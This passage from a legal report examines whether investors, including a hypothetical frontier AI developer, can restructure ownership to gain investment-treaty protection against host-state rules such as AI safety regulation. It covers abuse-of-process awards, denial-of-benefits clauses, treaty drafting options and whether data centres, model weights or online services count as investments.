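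Evidence of legal advice also weakened the claimant's case. Each side had to list the documents it was withholding as confidential, and the claimant's list included emails with subject lines such as "Arbitration under the HK BIT". According to Global Arbitration News, the emails went back to July 2010, and important exchanges coincided with the internal approval of the restructuring. The tribunal accepted that companies often take early advice on the worst case out of prudence. But it found that this dispute had been "not only foreseeable but actually foreseen" and, seeing no convincing business reason for the restructuring, concluded that its main and perhaps only purpose was to bring this claim.

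#### Winning and paying for it

Australia had also argued that it never properly admitted the investment, because the company's application to the foreign investment authorities did not mention a possible treaty claim. The tribunal rejected this objection because the application rules did not clearly require that information and parts of the government already knew that Philip Morris meant to challenge the law. If the Treasury missed the connection, that was a flaw in Australia's own procedures. But the approval did not protect Philip Morris's claim, since a host government can approve a change of ownership and still object later that the claim is abusive.

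Australia's failed admission objection reduced the costs it recovered. Under the UNCITRAL rules for the case, the loser normally pays, but the tribunal may divide the costs if that is reasonable. In its March 2017 costs award, the Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal stated that a government facing an abusive claim should not, in principle, have to pay for its defence. It nevertheless awarded Australia less because the objection had required separate evidence and long argument about Australian administrative law, without which the arbitrators could have finished sooner and at lower cost.

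The published award leaves out the cost figures. A freedom of information request later showed that Australia had spent almost A$24 million on outside lawyers and arbitration fees, and Law360's *Philip Morris Paid Half Of Australia's Arbitration Costs* puts the company's share at half, or $8.4 million. An earlier report, republished by the tobacco-control group SEATCA, gave a total of A$39 million, which may have included the government's internal costs. Even on the lower figure, Australia paid about A$12 million to defeat an abusive claim.

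Other states cannot count on even this much. Philip Morris lost a separate claim against Uruguay only after the tribunal heard the whole case, and *Philip Morris vs. tobacco control* (Voon and Mitchell, 2016) cautions that the circumstances of the Australian investment may not recur elsewhere. Costs orders in abuse cases also vary. Phoenix had to pay all costs, while Cascade had to pay the full cost of the arbitration but only half of Turkey's legal fees.

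### Reasonable prospect or very high probability

The Pac Rim tribunal ruled in 2012 that a restructuring becomes abusive once a particular dispute is "a very high probability", and that a merely possible dispute is not enough. The Philip Morris tribunal placed foreseeability between these two extremes. On its test, an investor can foresee a dispute once there is "a reasonable prospect" of the state taking some step that the investor could challenge under the treaty.

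They described the existing tests as broadly similar, but the new wording favours states. IISD's *Corporate restructuring and abuse of rights* calls the new threshold lower, and so does Williams, who had spent three years working on Australia's legal defence of plain packaging. The difference could have mattered in this case, because it is hard to show that a dispute was very highly probable in September 2010, when the government had no majority in parliament and the opposition was undecided. Australia might still have won under the stricter test, given the finding that the company actually foresaw the dispute, but winning would have been harder.

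Six years later, the Cascade tribunal adopted the lower standard. Cascade, a Belgian company that had bought shares in a Turkish business, argued that a dispute had to be highly probable. The tribunal rejected this test because it would favor investors who arranged a sham early over those who arranged one late. The test would also make the result depend on how quickly the state acted, although the tribunal's concern is with what the investor did. The arbitrators required a "significant" risk of harmful government action, meaning a real and credible one, and declined to put a number on it.

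The tribunal also rejected Cascade's argument that the state had to show that the investor itself foresaw the dispute. It held that it is enough if a reasonable investor would have foreseen the dispute after proper inquiries, since anyone planning to abuse a treaty has good reason not to write the plan down. The arbitrators conceded that this test might sometimes catch an investor who was merely careless.

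Investors' lawyers dislike the lower test. Wolters Kluwer's commentary on Philip Morris argues that governments and their policies change all the time, so investors cannot tell when it becomes too late to restructure. It proposes using the date on which the state adopts the measure. A reader added that India's Law Commission proposes reforms every year, some of which become law, and that many bills lapse and later return.

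Using the adoption date would be clearer, but the timing objection already uses that date, so almost nothing of the doctrine would remain. Levy would have kept her claim by nine days, and Halden could wait until the day before the vote to form its Dutch company. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger for the early stages of policy. Australia first considered plain packaging in 1995, and its task force recommended it in 2009. The tribunal said the dispute was foreseeable "at least" after the April 2010 announcement, so it did not decide whether an official recommendation would have been enough.

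### How specific the foreseen measure must be

Cascade also argued that the investor had to foresee the very dispute that later arose. The tribunal disagreed, because states have many legal tools and it is often difficult to predict which one they will use. It is enough for the investor to foresee that the state will respond to their conflict with some harmful action serious enough to support a treaty claim.

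On this reasoning, if the host country announces licensing for large training runs, Halden restructures, and the country later bans them instead, the switch to a ban will not save Halden's claim. The outcome is harder to predict when an investor expects more regulation of its industry but does not know what kind. Tidewater and Mobil allow companies to guard against general risk, but it is unclear when a trend towards regulation becomes a specific dispute. Cascade gives only limited help because the tribunal was concerned with hostility towards one business and redactions hide most of the facts. Plain packaging did apply to a whole industry, but by September 2010 the government had announced the measure and a timetable, and Philip Morris had already threatened to sue.

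### Motive, and whether mixed motives save a claim

Tribunals do not object to treaty protection as a motive in itself. Mobil restructured mainly or entirely for that purpose and was still able to sue over the later nationalisation. Foreseeability is not fatal by itself either, if the investor had independent business reasons. Taken together, the awards point to the following results:

| | Business reasons decided the restructuring | Treaty access decided it |
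|---|---|---|
| **Dispute not foreseeable** | Claim allowed | Claim allowed (Mobil, Tidewater) |
| **Dispute foreseeable** | Claim normally allowed | Abuse (Gremcitel, Philip Morris) |

Many restructurings will have both business and treaty motives. The Phoenix tribunal condemned transactions whose "sole purpose" was access to the treaty, a test that a company could pass by showing almost any other benefit. Australia argued in Philip Morris that even a partial desire for treaty access should be enough to make a claim abusive. The Philip Morris tribunal asked which reason was "determinative". Under that test, a claim should survive if the company would have made the same transfer anyway to save tax, even if its lawyers also welcomed the treaty. But the tribunal never had to apply the test to a close case, because it did not accept that the business reasons had played any decisive part.

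The Cascade tribunal weighed risk and purpose together. A genuine investor may knowingly buy into a country where trouble is likely, hoping to survive it and earn a return. The same purchase looks like a sham if it has no real commercial reason. This approach probably works better than a rigid test, but it gives a company little certainty in advance.

Cascade and Philip Morris also differ on why a restructured claim is abusive. The Cascade arbitrators objected to domestic investors giving their business a foreign nationality, because the treaties exist to encourage foreign investment. They allowed that the doctrine could also apply to a sale to an outsider, but expected that a genuine arm's-length sale at a fair price would rarely raise concern. Philip Morris was never a domestic investor in Australia. Its business was real and already in Swiss hands, and it told the tribunal that it had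 not turned a domestic dispute into an international one. It lost anyway, because it had obtained treaty rights for a dispute it could already foresee. Halden, an American company with a real data centre, is in much the same position as Philip Morris.

The choice between these ideas affects which claims an investor loses after an abusive restructuring. Williams reads Philip Morris as barring only the dispute that was foreseeable. On that reading, Halden's Dutch company could not sue over the training ban but might still sue over an unrelated seizure ten years later. The Cascade tribunal concluded that a sham transaction does not create a protected investment at all, which would seem to rule out the later claim too.

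Companies have learned from the evidence in Philip Morris. Global Arbitration News advises them to take treaty advice early, document the tax and management reasons for a restructuring, and word requests for legal advice so that they do not imply that a dispute is foreseeable. A group that follows this advice will leave a much better record than Philip Morris did, whatever its real motive. The objective test in Cascade limits the benefit on foreseeability, because announcements and timetables are public, but it does less to help a state prove why the company restructured.

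### Recent extensions of the doctrine

Since Cascade, tribunals have applied the doctrine beyond restructuring. Polonskaya and Hajjar discuss WM Mining v. Mongolia, in which an American company owned mining licences through a Swiss subsidiary. Mongolia restricted mining near rivers, and the company gave notice of a dispute in 2013. Mongolia restored the licence areas in 2015 and, hearing nothing more, believed the matter closed. Meanwhile, the Swiss subsidiary went into liquidation, and the American parent made several deals to get ahead of the other creditors. When those failed, and after the liquidator had started its own treaty claim, the parent sued Mongolia in 2021. It gave the government 21 days to respond instead of the treaty's six months, arguing that it was only renewing its 2013 notice.

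The tribunal found an abuse of process, although nobody had changed the company's nationality, because the parent was using arbitration to gain an advantage over creditors, which is not what arbitration is for. It added that there is no closed list of abusive conduct, and gave restructuring to obtain jurisdiction and bringing multiple proceedings as examples. This open-ended approach makes the doctrine more useful to states but less predictable, since a claimant has to guess what a tribunal will consider the proper purpose of a claim.

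The reference to multiple proceedings matters for any group that keeps companies of several nationalities in one ownership chain. In Orascom v. Algeria, the tribunal held that an investor controlling such a chain abuses the system if it uses several treaties to claim for the same loss. Groups still bring parallel cases. In the dispute behind the Singapore International Commercial Court's *2026 SGHCI 1* (2026), a holding company sued a state under a bilateral treaty, and the next day British companies in the same chain sued it under the Energy Charter Treaty, an agreement among many countries on energy investment. Tribunals do not always dismiss parallel claims, however. In Ampal v. Egypt, the tribunal considered two claims over the same interest abusive but found no bad faith and let the investor cure the problem by choosing one.

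## Which treaty clauses keep out investors who restructure?

To win on abuse of process, a state has to show what the investor could foresee and why it restructured, mostly from records that the investor holds. Some treaty clauses avoid this difficulty by excluding a company based on who owns it, what it does in its home state or what the dispute is about, regardless of why it restructured.

The best-known clause is denial of benefits. In the Energy Charter Treaty's version, which Baltag and Mistelis quote in *ECT Modernisation Perspectives* (2020), each state "reserves the right to deny the advantages" of the treaty's investment protections to a company that is owned or controlled by nationals of a third state and has "no substantial business activities" in the state where it is organised. The clause in CAFTA, the free trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican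 Republic, also covers companies owned by the host state's own nationals, which stops a local businessman from suing his own government through a foreign shell.

Most treaties do not define "substantial". In Amto v. Ukraine (2008), the tribunal considered the substance of the investor's business activity rather than its size, and found that a Latvian company with an office and a small permanent staff met the requirement.

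### Pac Rim v. El Salvador

Pacific Rim, a Canadian gold-mining company, held its Salvadoran business through a Cayman Islands subsidiary, Pac Rim Cayman. In 2004 the group applied for an environmental permit and a concession to mine its El Dorado deposit, but El Salvador granted neither. Canada was not a member of CAFTA or, at the time, of ICSID. On 13 December 2007, the group turned Pac Rim Cayman into a Nevada company, which made it American. Three months later, newspapers reported that President Antonio Saca opposed new mining permits. Pac Rim Cayman sued in April 2009 for more than $314 million.

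El Salvador's main objection was abuse of process. In ICSID's *Decision on the Respondent's Jurisdictional Objections* (2012), the arbitrators found that gaining access to CAFTA had been one of the principal purposes of the company's move from the Cayman Islands to Nevada. The company said it moved to save administrative costs, but it produced no evidence that a Nevada company was much cheaper to run than a Cayman one.

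The objection failed anyway, because the tribunal did not think a specific dispute had been highly probable in December 2007. Officials had missed their legal deadlines, but they were still asking for information and holding meetings in 2008, so Pac Rim could reasonably believe a permit was possible. It had also narrowed its treaty claim at the hearing to losses from March 2008 onwards. El Salvador cited press reports from 2006 and 2007 of its environment ministers' concerns about mining. Those reports might have mattered more under the lower threshold that the Philip Morris tribunal later adopted.

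El Salvador then won on denial of benefits. The tribunal held that only the claimant's own activities counted, not those of the rest of its group. It accepted that the group had a real presence in Nevada, where chief executive Thomas Shrake ran it and its senior geologists worked, and that another Nevada subsidiary had supplied much of the capital. But Shrake testified that the claimant had no employees, office or bank account in its Cayman years and that "its purpose is to hold." The tribunal found no material difference after the claimant moved to Nevada.

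The ownership condition was simpler because a Canadian company owned all of Pac Rim Cayman. Pac Rim Cayman argued that most of its parent's shareholders had US addresses, but CAFTA counts only US citizens and people who owe the United States permanent allegiance.

A better-advised group could have passed this test. The arbitrators said that a traditional holding company might qualify, and that such a company usually has a board, minutes, a continuous physical presence and a bank account. Pacific Rim might have avoided the problem by placing the Salvadoran shares under Pacific Rim Exploration, the Nevada company that did the group's prospecting. Denial of benefits therefore works best against hurried or careless restructuring.

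A denial-of-benefits clause protects a state only under the treaty that contains it. IISD's *Pac Rim v. El Salvador* (2018) describes how the case continued for four more years under El Salvador's own investment law, which the tribunal read as consent to arbitrate with foreign investors. In 2016 the tribunal rejected the remaining claims because the company had never obtained the required consent from landowners. El Salvador recovered $8 million of its $12 million in costs.

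### Can a state use the clause after it has been sued?

El Salvador denied benefits in August 2010, fifteen months after Pac Rim filed its claim. The ICSID tribunal in Plama v. Bulgaria (2005) would have considered this too late. Plama, a Cypriot company, invested in a Bulgarian refinery in 1998 and filed its claim in December 2002. Bulgaria denied it the benefits of the Energy Charter Treaty two months later.

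The Plama tribunal reasoned that a state that "reserves the right" to deny benefits must exercise that right, and that the denial takes effect only from then on. Before it invests, a company can rearrange its ownership or take its money elsewhere. Afterwards it has fewer choices, so it needs to know beforehand whether the treaty protects it. Bulgaria exercised the right in February 2003, so Plama kept its protection for everything that had happened before then. The tribunal also held that Bulgaria could deny only the treaty's substantive protections, not the right to arbitrate, because otherwise the state would judge its own case.

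Later Energy Charter tribunals mostly agreed. Baltag and Mistelis cite Khan Resources v. Mongolia, which also required the state to exercise its right to deny benefits actively, and Ascom v. Kazakhstan, where the arbitrators thought a state had to do so before the dispute arose. Silva Romero's *Denial of Benefits in Investment Arbitration* lists Plama and Yukos v. Russia among the decisions giving denial only prospective effect.

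Tribunals under other treaties have disagreed. In EMELEC v. Ecuador and Ulysseas v. Ecuador, the arbitrators let the state deny benefits when it raised its objections to jurisdiction. The tribunal in Guaracachi v. Bolivia did the same, reasoning that a state can deny the benefits once an investor claims them, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Invocation of Denial of Benefits Clauses* (2014). The Pac Rim tribunal set the deadline at the state's main written defence, the last point at which ICSID's rules then allowed an objection to jurisdiction. It added that El Salvador's consent to arbitration had been subject to the clause from the start, so El Salvador was not withdrawing consent by invoking it.

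Differences in wording explain only part of this split. The Energy Charter clause is unusual in covering just one part of the treaty, but like the US treaty with Ecuador, it "reserves the right" to deny benefits. The practical argument favours the later awards. The United States told the Pac Rim tribunal that an earlier deadline would force each government to monitor the ownership and business activities of every investor from six other countries. El Salvador did not learn until June 2008, when Pac Rim Cayman answered an unrelated query, that the company had become American.

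Plama's concern for investors who plan ahead is also weak when applied to a company that restructures late, because the company has already invested and its lawyers have presumably read the treaty they are moving it into. The tribunal answered that the clause alone is "at best only half a notice", but said that a general declaration in the state's official gazette would be enough. A government bound by a clause of this kind could publish such a declaration now without renegotiating the treaty.

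Newer texts remove doubt about how and when a state may deny treaty benefits. The European Union proposed in 2020 that a state using the Energy Charter clause should need no "prior publicity or additional formality". India's model treaty lets a state deny benefits "at any time, including after the institution of arbitration proceedings".

In the recent case Lynton v. Ecuador, the Nevada company Lynton claimed $214 million over a general regulatory measure, Ecuador's 2011 ban on gambling. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Final Award* (2025), Ecuador argued that Lynton had taken back shares in its Ecuadorian companies only after President Correa announced the ban, to gain treaty protection. Lynton's two owners could not remember under cross-examination why they had reversed the transfers. The majority did not need to decide the point because it held that Lynton lacked substantial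 business activities in the United States, as Simson (2025) reports in *Denial Of Benefits Clause Key In Nixing $214M Ecuador Claim*. One arbitrator dissented because one of the owners had used Lynton to run their joint business from the United States since 2008.

### Requirements in the definition of an investor

A treaty can also put the activity test into its definition of an investor. CETA, the 2016 agreement between Canada and the European Union, covers a company if it has "substantial business activities in the territory" of its home state, or if a citizen of that state or a company that meets this test owns or controls it. The host state does not have to invoke the test, so there is no dispute over timing, and the investor has to prove that it qualifies.

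The Dutch model treaty of 2019 goes further and lists possible signs of substantial activity, including the number and qualifications of employees, turnover, and an office or research laboratory in the Netherlands. Halden's Dutch company, which only holds shares, would probably not meet the substantial activity requirement. But the model is a starting point for negotiations and does not change Dutch treaties already in force.

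Seat clauses can have a similar effect if tribunals interpret them strictly, because an investor would then need real management in the home state, which costs more than a registered address. In Europa Nova v. Czech Republic, the claimant lost because it could not show that it had a "permanent seat" in its home state, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Zeph Investments v. Australia* (2026) notes.

Under a few treaties, an investor's protection can depend on who ultimately owns or controls it. The USMCA, which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 2020, bars certain claims by companies that investors from "non-market" economies own or control, a provision aimed mainly at China. An ultimate-control test is much harder to avoid than an activity test, because Halden would have to change its owners instead of just hiring staff.

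The Zeph case depended on the meaning of "made" in a regional trade agreement, which protects an investor that "seeks to make, is making, or has made an investment". Clive Palmer, an Australian businessman, ultimately owned the mining company Mineralogy. While Mineralogy was in a domestic arbitration with Western Australia, he placed a New Zealand company above it in late 2018 and then Zeph, a Singaporean company, in early 2019. In 2020 Western Australia passed a law cancelling two arbitration awards in Mineralogy's favour, and Zeph sued Australia for $198 billion under the agreement.

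The tribunal in *Zeph v Australia* decided in September 2025 that an investor must commit resources to make an investment, and that passive ownership is not enough. Zeph had acquired Mineralogy by issuing about six million of its own shares, which were worth nothing because its only asset had been one Singapore dollar. The tribunal therefore dismissed the claim without deciding whether the restructuring was abusive. A Swiss court confirmed the outcome in 2026, according to Clyde & Co's *Zeph v Australia* (2026).

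Treaty structuring within a group is often this kind of paper exchange. If Halden simply transfers its local firm to a new Dutch company, that company has contributed nothing either. Whether this matters depends on the treaty's wording and the tribunal. In Vannessa Ventures v. Venezuela, the majority accepted, with considerable reluctance, that a purchase price of $50 was enough.

### Clauses aimed at restructuring itself

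Some recent texts turn the abuse doctrine into a treaty rule. Their thresholds differ:

| Text | Operative words | When restructuring counts | Purpose required |
|---|---|---|---|
| CETA (2016) | "conduct amounting to an abuse of process" | Left to the tribunal | Left to the tribunal |
| EU–Vietnam investment agreement (2019) | "foreseeable on the basis of a high degree of probability" | Dispute existing or highly probable | Suing was the main purpose |
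| Dutch model treaty (2019) | "with a main purpose to gain the protection" | Dispute existing or foreseeable | Protection was a main purpose |
| Indian model treaty (2015) | "with the primary purpose of gaining access" | At any time | Access to arbitration was the primary purpose |

CETA's clause adds little, since a tribunal could refuse an abusive claim without it. The EU–Vietnam text is close to the Pac Rim standard, which investors prefer. The Dutch wording is better for states because the dispute only has to be foreseeable and gaining treaty protection only has to be "a main purpose" of the restructuring, so an investor that also had a genuine tax motive could still lose.

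India's clause has no foreseeability requirement. Mobil would probably have lost under it, because the arbitrators found that access to ICSID was the main and perhaps only purpose of its restructuring. Halden could lose even if it formed its Dutch company years before anyone proposed a training ban. The state would still have to prove the company's purpose, which is easier when the company has no other function.

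How far India's partners will accept such terms is a separate question. WilmerHale's *The India-Israel BIT* (2026) describes the treaty as India's first with a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, since India overhauled its treaties between 2015 and 2017.

### Excluding a subject from arbitration

A treaty can also exclude certain kinds of dispute, whoever brings them. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which twelve countries signed in 2016 after Philip Morris had sued Australia, allows a state to deny investor-state arbitration for "claims challenging a tobacco control measure". The state can do so before or after an investor files a claim, and the tribunal must then dismiss any such claim. The United States withdrew in 2017, but the remaining members kept the clause in their successor agreement.

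With this clause, Australia would not have needed evidence about Philip Morris's motives, and it would not have mattered how long a tobacco company had owned the business. The clause does not affect disputes between states, and a company blocked under the Partnership might find an older treaty without a tobacco exception. In 2020, Australia replaced one such treaty, its 1993 agreement with Hong Kong, with a new one that excludes tobacco control from arbitration.

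Drafters also have to know which measures to exclude. Tobacco control was an established field with recognisable measures when negotiators wrote the clause, but AI safety rules are newer and more varied, and most treaties in force predate them.

### Ending or narrowing a treaty

A state can leave a treaty, but most treaties have a sunset clause that protects existing investments for a fixed period afterwards, often ten to twenty years. Ecuador ended its treaty with the United States in 2018, yet Lynton could still bring a case in 2023. Venezuela ended its treaty with the Netherlands in 2008, but the treaty protected existing investments until 2023. Britain has left the Energy Charter Treaty, which has a twenty-year sunset period.

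The two states can agree to cancel the sunset period. War on Want's *Ending the UK's exposure to corporate courts (ISDS)* (2026), a campaign group's briefing, urges Britain to seek such agreements for its roughly 80 treaties with investor-state arbitration. It also cites an analysis of 74 studies, which concluded that these treaties do practically nothing to attract foreign investors. If so, a country would lose little foreign investment by ending them, but it would have to end most of them to keep out investors who restructure, since they could use any that remain.

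The European Union has done the most to keep out investors who restructure. In 2018 its Court of Justice ruled on an award that the Dutch insurer Achmea had won against Slovakia. The Court held that the arbitration clause in the Dutch–Slovak treaty was incompatible with EU law, because arbitrators might have to interpret EU law without being able to refer questions to the Court. In 2020 most member states agreed to end the investment treaties among themselves and cancel their sunset clauses. Halden's Dutch company therefore offers little treaty protection for a data centre in another EU country, although a Swiss or Singaporean company might still provide it.

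Courts outside Europe still face this dispute because of old awards and the Energy Charter Treaty. Law360's *Investor Says $68M Bulgaria Award Can't Be Nixed* reports that an investor has asked a US appeals court to enforce its award, arguing that Bulgaria's entry into the EU did not displace the treaty. A state raised a similar objection in the Energy Charter case before the Singapore International Commercial Court.

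The USMCA instead cut back investor-state arbitration in North America, ending it between the United States and Canada. Between the United States and Mexico, most investors can bring claims only for discrimination and direct expropriation, and they must first spend up to thirty months in local courts. They cannot bring claims for indirect expropriation or breach of fair and equitable treatment, the claims Halden would want to bring against a training ban.

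After NAFTA ended, investors had three more years to bring claims under its rules. Access Business Group filed within that period, seeking $2.7 billion over land that Mexico transferred in July 2022, but lost. Its tribunal held in November 2025 that the extension did not cover measures taken after NAFTA had ended, according to Particle.news' *ICSID Tribunal Tosses $2.7 Billion Access Business Claim Against Mexico*. A normal sunset clause also protects existing investments against later measures, so this reading gives investors much less protection.

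### Which clauses go with fewer claims?

A law-review study examined how treaty wording related to 1,060 claims that investors filed before 2020 under 2,148 treaties. It used a language model to represent the meaning of each treaty's provisions on investor treatment, expropriation and the filing of claims as numbers, then scored how closely each provision resembled its counterpart in the 2012 US model treaty. The study also included 27 clauses, such as exceptions for taxation, that UNCTAD's researchers had coded by hand. It used a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of rare events, to estimate how each feature related to the number of claims per treaty per year, controlling for financial crises and a country's record of earlier claims.

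Filing provisions close to the American model went with more claims. The coefficient was 9.96 with all the clauses included, so a rise of 0.1 in the similarity score went with about 2.7 times as many claims. Similar wording on expropriation went with fewer. Several clauses also went with fewer claims, other things being equal:

| Clause | Difference in expected claims |
|---|---|
| Government procurement excluded from the treaty | 88% fewer |
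| General regulation excluded from expropriation | 85% fewer |
| Corporate social responsibility provision | 72% fewer |
| Time limit for filing | 66% fewer |
| Investor must choose between local courts and arbitration | 60% fewer |

These percentages come from converting the study's coefficients, and not all of them are robust. About 98 per cent of the treaty-years had no claims, so the study ran a second model designed for data with many zeros. In that model, the social responsibility result disappeared, while the procurement, time-limit and choice-of-forum results became stronger. Other clauses meant to protect states were associated with more claims. In the first model, treaties that affirm a right to regulate had over three times as many claims. The study calls the evidence on deterrent clauses inconclusive.

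The model does not prove that adding one of these clauses would prevent claims. Countries that expect to be sued may be more likely to demand protective wording, which could explain the result on the right to regulate. The model also does not account for how much investment each treaty covers, and a treaty between countries that invest little in each other will produce few claims whatever its text.

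Investors can choose which treaty they use, so a strict time limit might reduce claims under one treaty only because investors restructure into another. The host state would then face as many cases as before.

The study also did not test denial of benefits clauses, seat requirements or ultimate-control tests, which bear most directly on restructuring. Its raw claim counts cannot show whether these clauses work. The Energy Charter Treaty and NAFTA have the most claims in the study, 168 and 92, even though both have denial of benefits clauses. But both treaties cover a great deal of investment, and most of those claimants may have had real businesses in their home states.

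## Could a frontier AI developer obtain treaty protection this way?

In the examples so far, Halden has a data centre, which fits an investment treaty well, but many of a frontier developer's other assets fit less well. Its most valuable asset may be a file of model weights, which it can copy to any country, and it may have millions of users in a country where it has no office. It is much less clear that the weights or the user base would count as an investment in the host state's territory.

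### The Salini criteria

Most treaties define investment broadly, so a developer will usually own something that qualifies. Lightfoot and colleagues point to a few treaties, including the one between Mexico and China, that define investment by a closed list and may be harder for technology companies to use.

An investor that goes to ICSID faces a further test, because the ICSID Convention covers only disputes over an "investment" and does not define the word. In Salini v. Morocco (2001), a case about a motorway contract, the tribunal looked for four features, which lawyers now call the Salini criteria:

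- The investor contributes money or other assets.
- The project lasts for a substantial time.
- The investor bears some risk.
- The project contributes to the host state's economic development.

McLaughlin (2023) notes in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law* that ICSID tribunals have not always insisted on all four. Tribunals outside ICSID tend to require only the first three, even where the treaty does not mention them. If Halden doubted it could show a benefit to the host country's economy, it could file under the UNCITRAL rules instead, provided the treaty offers them.

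Tribunals also tend to consider a business as a whole. In Holiday Inns v. Morocco, the arbitrators reasoned that an investor makes an investment through many legal acts, and that judging each one separately would be unrealistic. This helps a developer with a real local business, because its office, staff, servers and licence to run the model might together form one investment, even if a tribunal would reject some of them individually. A developer gains nothing from this approach if its only local asset is one that a tribunal might not accept as an investment.

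### Data centres and local subsidiaries

A data centre easily meets the Salini criteria. The owner spends heavily at the start, expects to earn the money back over many years and may not succeed. Lightfoot and colleagues expect data centres that technology companies build or lease abroad to qualify under most BITs. Rights to land, water, power and a grid connection may also qualify. Quinn Emanuel notes that these can be worth as much as the building, since a finished data centre without electricity or an operating permit may lose most of its planned value.

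The AI developer may not own the data centre, which would make treaty protection harder to obtain. Financing arrangements often divide a project, with one company owning the land, another the chips and a third the operating contracts. A developer that rents computing power from Amazon or Microsoft owns none of these. It does have a contract, which many treaties list as an investment, and a commitment lasting several years would help to show duration and risk. But a tribunal could see the developer as a customer buying a service, in which case only the cloud company would have an investment in the data centre.

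The safety rule must also harm the asset that the treaty protects. A ban on large training runs would leave much of Halden's data centre idle, but a duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities would have little effect on the data centre, because it could keep running that model or another company's. The burden of testing would fall mainly on the company that provides the model.

Shares in a local subsidiary almost always count as an investment, and some tribunals have accepted a very small local presence. In SGS v. Philippines, the claimant provided most of its services outside the country but had a liaison office there with several employees, who coordinated much of the work. The tribunal found this connection sufficient. A Halden office with a handful of staff might therefore support a claim, but probably not a large one. If the office only does marketing and passes its revenue to Delaware,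 its shares are worth little, however much Halden as a whole earns in the country.

### Weights and intellectual property

Lightfoot and colleagues think treaty definitions are broad enough to include software, source code and data, but stress that arbitrators have not yet tested this. The question is harder for model weights, because it is not obvious what kind of property they are.

McLaughlin argues that an AI system can qualify as protected intellectual property through copyright, patents or trade secrets. Copyright is a doubtful basis for protecting weights. EU law protects a computer program if it is "the author's own intellectual creation", but the training process sets the weights, and no programmer chooses them. British law may be more favourable, since it gives the copyright in a computer-generated work to the person who arranged for its creation, but Australia has no such rule.

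Patents are an equally poor fit. The European Patent Office treats an algorithm as mathematics unless it has a technical character, as with a neural network used in a heart monitor to detect irregular heartbeats. A general-purpose model has no single technical use like this.

Trade secrecy fits model weights best. A 2016 EU directive protects information that is secret, is valuable because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. Closely guarded weights seem to meet all these conditions. Developers that publish their weights cannot use this argument, so they may have the weakest claim to own a protected asset.

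Even a valid trade secret may not be an investment in the host state. McLaughlin explains that treaty protection may depend on whether local law recognises the right, and countries differ considerably on trade secrets. In Bridgestone v. Panama, the tribunal held that a trademark counts as an investment only if its owner exploits it and it has the characteristics of an investment. By analogy, Halden would have to run the model in the host country and earn money from it, because leaving an unused copy of its weights on a server there would not be enough.

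A treaty claim also depends on who owns the local rights. If the Delaware parent owns the weights and the Dutch company has no licence to use them, the Dutch company has no investment in them on which to base a claim.

Weights also differ from ordinary property because the same file can be in several countries at once. If the host country bans the model, Halden loses its local income but can still run its other copies. A claim for the full value of the weights would therefore usually fail. An order to hand the weights to a government might justify a larger claim, because a leak could destroy their secrecy everywhere.

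The status of data is even less certain. No published award has decided whether data is an investment, and many legal systems do not treat it as property. In McLaughlin's account, Horváth and Klinkmüller argued that data fails the Salini criteria, partly because it involves no risk, while Mitchell and Hepburn expected tribunals to accept as investments businesses that depend on moving data across borders. These positions are compatible, since a business can be an investment even if its data is not. A pending case, Einarsson v. Canada, may provide some guidance. In it, shareholders of a company that surveyed the seabed allege that Canada disclosed the company's seismic data without paying compensation.

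### Services sold from abroad

Suppose Halden has no office, servers or staff in the host state and only sells access to its model over the internet. Lightfoot and colleagues illustrate the problem with a social media company incorporated in one state, with servers in a second, users in a third and advertising revenue from a fourth. The treaty protects investments in the host state's territory, and it is unclear which of these four states the company's investment is in.

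Two NAFTA awards are unfavourable to such a company. In Bayview v. Mexico, American irrigation districts complained about Mexico's use of river water, but the tribunal held that the agreement gave no rights to investors whose investments were entirely in their own country. In Apotex v. United States, a Canadian drug company had worked to meet US rules so that it could sell its products there. The arbitrators found that it made the products in Canada and exported them, which was trade, not investment. A developer in San Francisco that spends heavily to make its model comply with European rules is in a very similar position.

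Other tribunals have been more flexible. In LESI v. Algeria, the tribunal accepted that an investor can commit part of its resources at home if they are for a project abroad. In Société Générale v. Dominican Republic, a French bank's loans to Dominican borrowers counted as investments in the Dominican Republic, even though the bank paid out the money from France. In European Media Ventures v. Czech Republic, a contract with a Czech television station over a broadcasting licence was enough. Lightfoot and colleagues conclude that tribunals weigh several factors and that local users and revenue may help.

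The warning about purely online companies still seems right, because the successful investors had a lasting relationship with a particular person or project in the host country. A five-year contract to run an AI system for the host country's tax office would resemble these cases, while a million monthly subscriptions that any user can cancel would resemble Apotex's exports.

A host country's own rules can also create the investment that a developer would otherwise lack. Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, suggests that a developer has arguably made an investment if the host country requires it to obtain a licence or install servers before offering its model there. A government that orders foreign AI companies to keep servers on its territory gains equipment it can inspect and seize, but it may also give those companies the investment they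 need to sue it under a treaty.

### Which states an American developer can already sue

An American developer needs a foreign holding company only where American treaties do not protect it. The United States has few investment treaties with rich countries. UNCTAD's *United States of America*, the database page for American treaties, lists 39 BITs in force, the latest from 2008. Most are with developing countries or former Soviet bloc countries.

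The list does not show which agreements let investors sue, but American BITs normally do. The position in the main jurisdictions with AI rules, or with large AI markets, is as follows:

| Host state | Agreement with the United States | Can an American company sue directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Slovakia | BIT | Yes |
| The other 18 EU members, including France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands | No investment treaty | No |
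| United Kingdom | No investment treaty | No |
| South Korea, Singapore | Free trade agreement with an investment chapter | Yes |
| Australia | Free trade agreement with an investment chapter | No, as it omits investor-state arbitration |
| Canada | USMCA | No |
| China, Japan, India | No investment treaty | No |

The EU's AI rules apply in all 27 member states, so a developer could choose where in the Union to invest. Halden could build its European data centre in Poland and bring a claim under the American-Polish treaty without a holding company. But the claim would cover only its losses in Poland, and Halden might prefer Frankfurt or Dublin for commercial reasons.

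To get treaty protection in Germany or France, Halden would need to invest through a company from a third country, which would have to be outside the EU after the Achmea ruling. Some EU countries do have investment treaties with non-EU countries. Huawei, for example, is suing Sweden under its treaty with China. Sweden has no investment treaty with the United States, so a Chinese AI developer may have better treaty protection in parts of western Europe than an American one. Ireland has signed hardly any investment treaties, so there may be no third country's treaty for Halden to use there.

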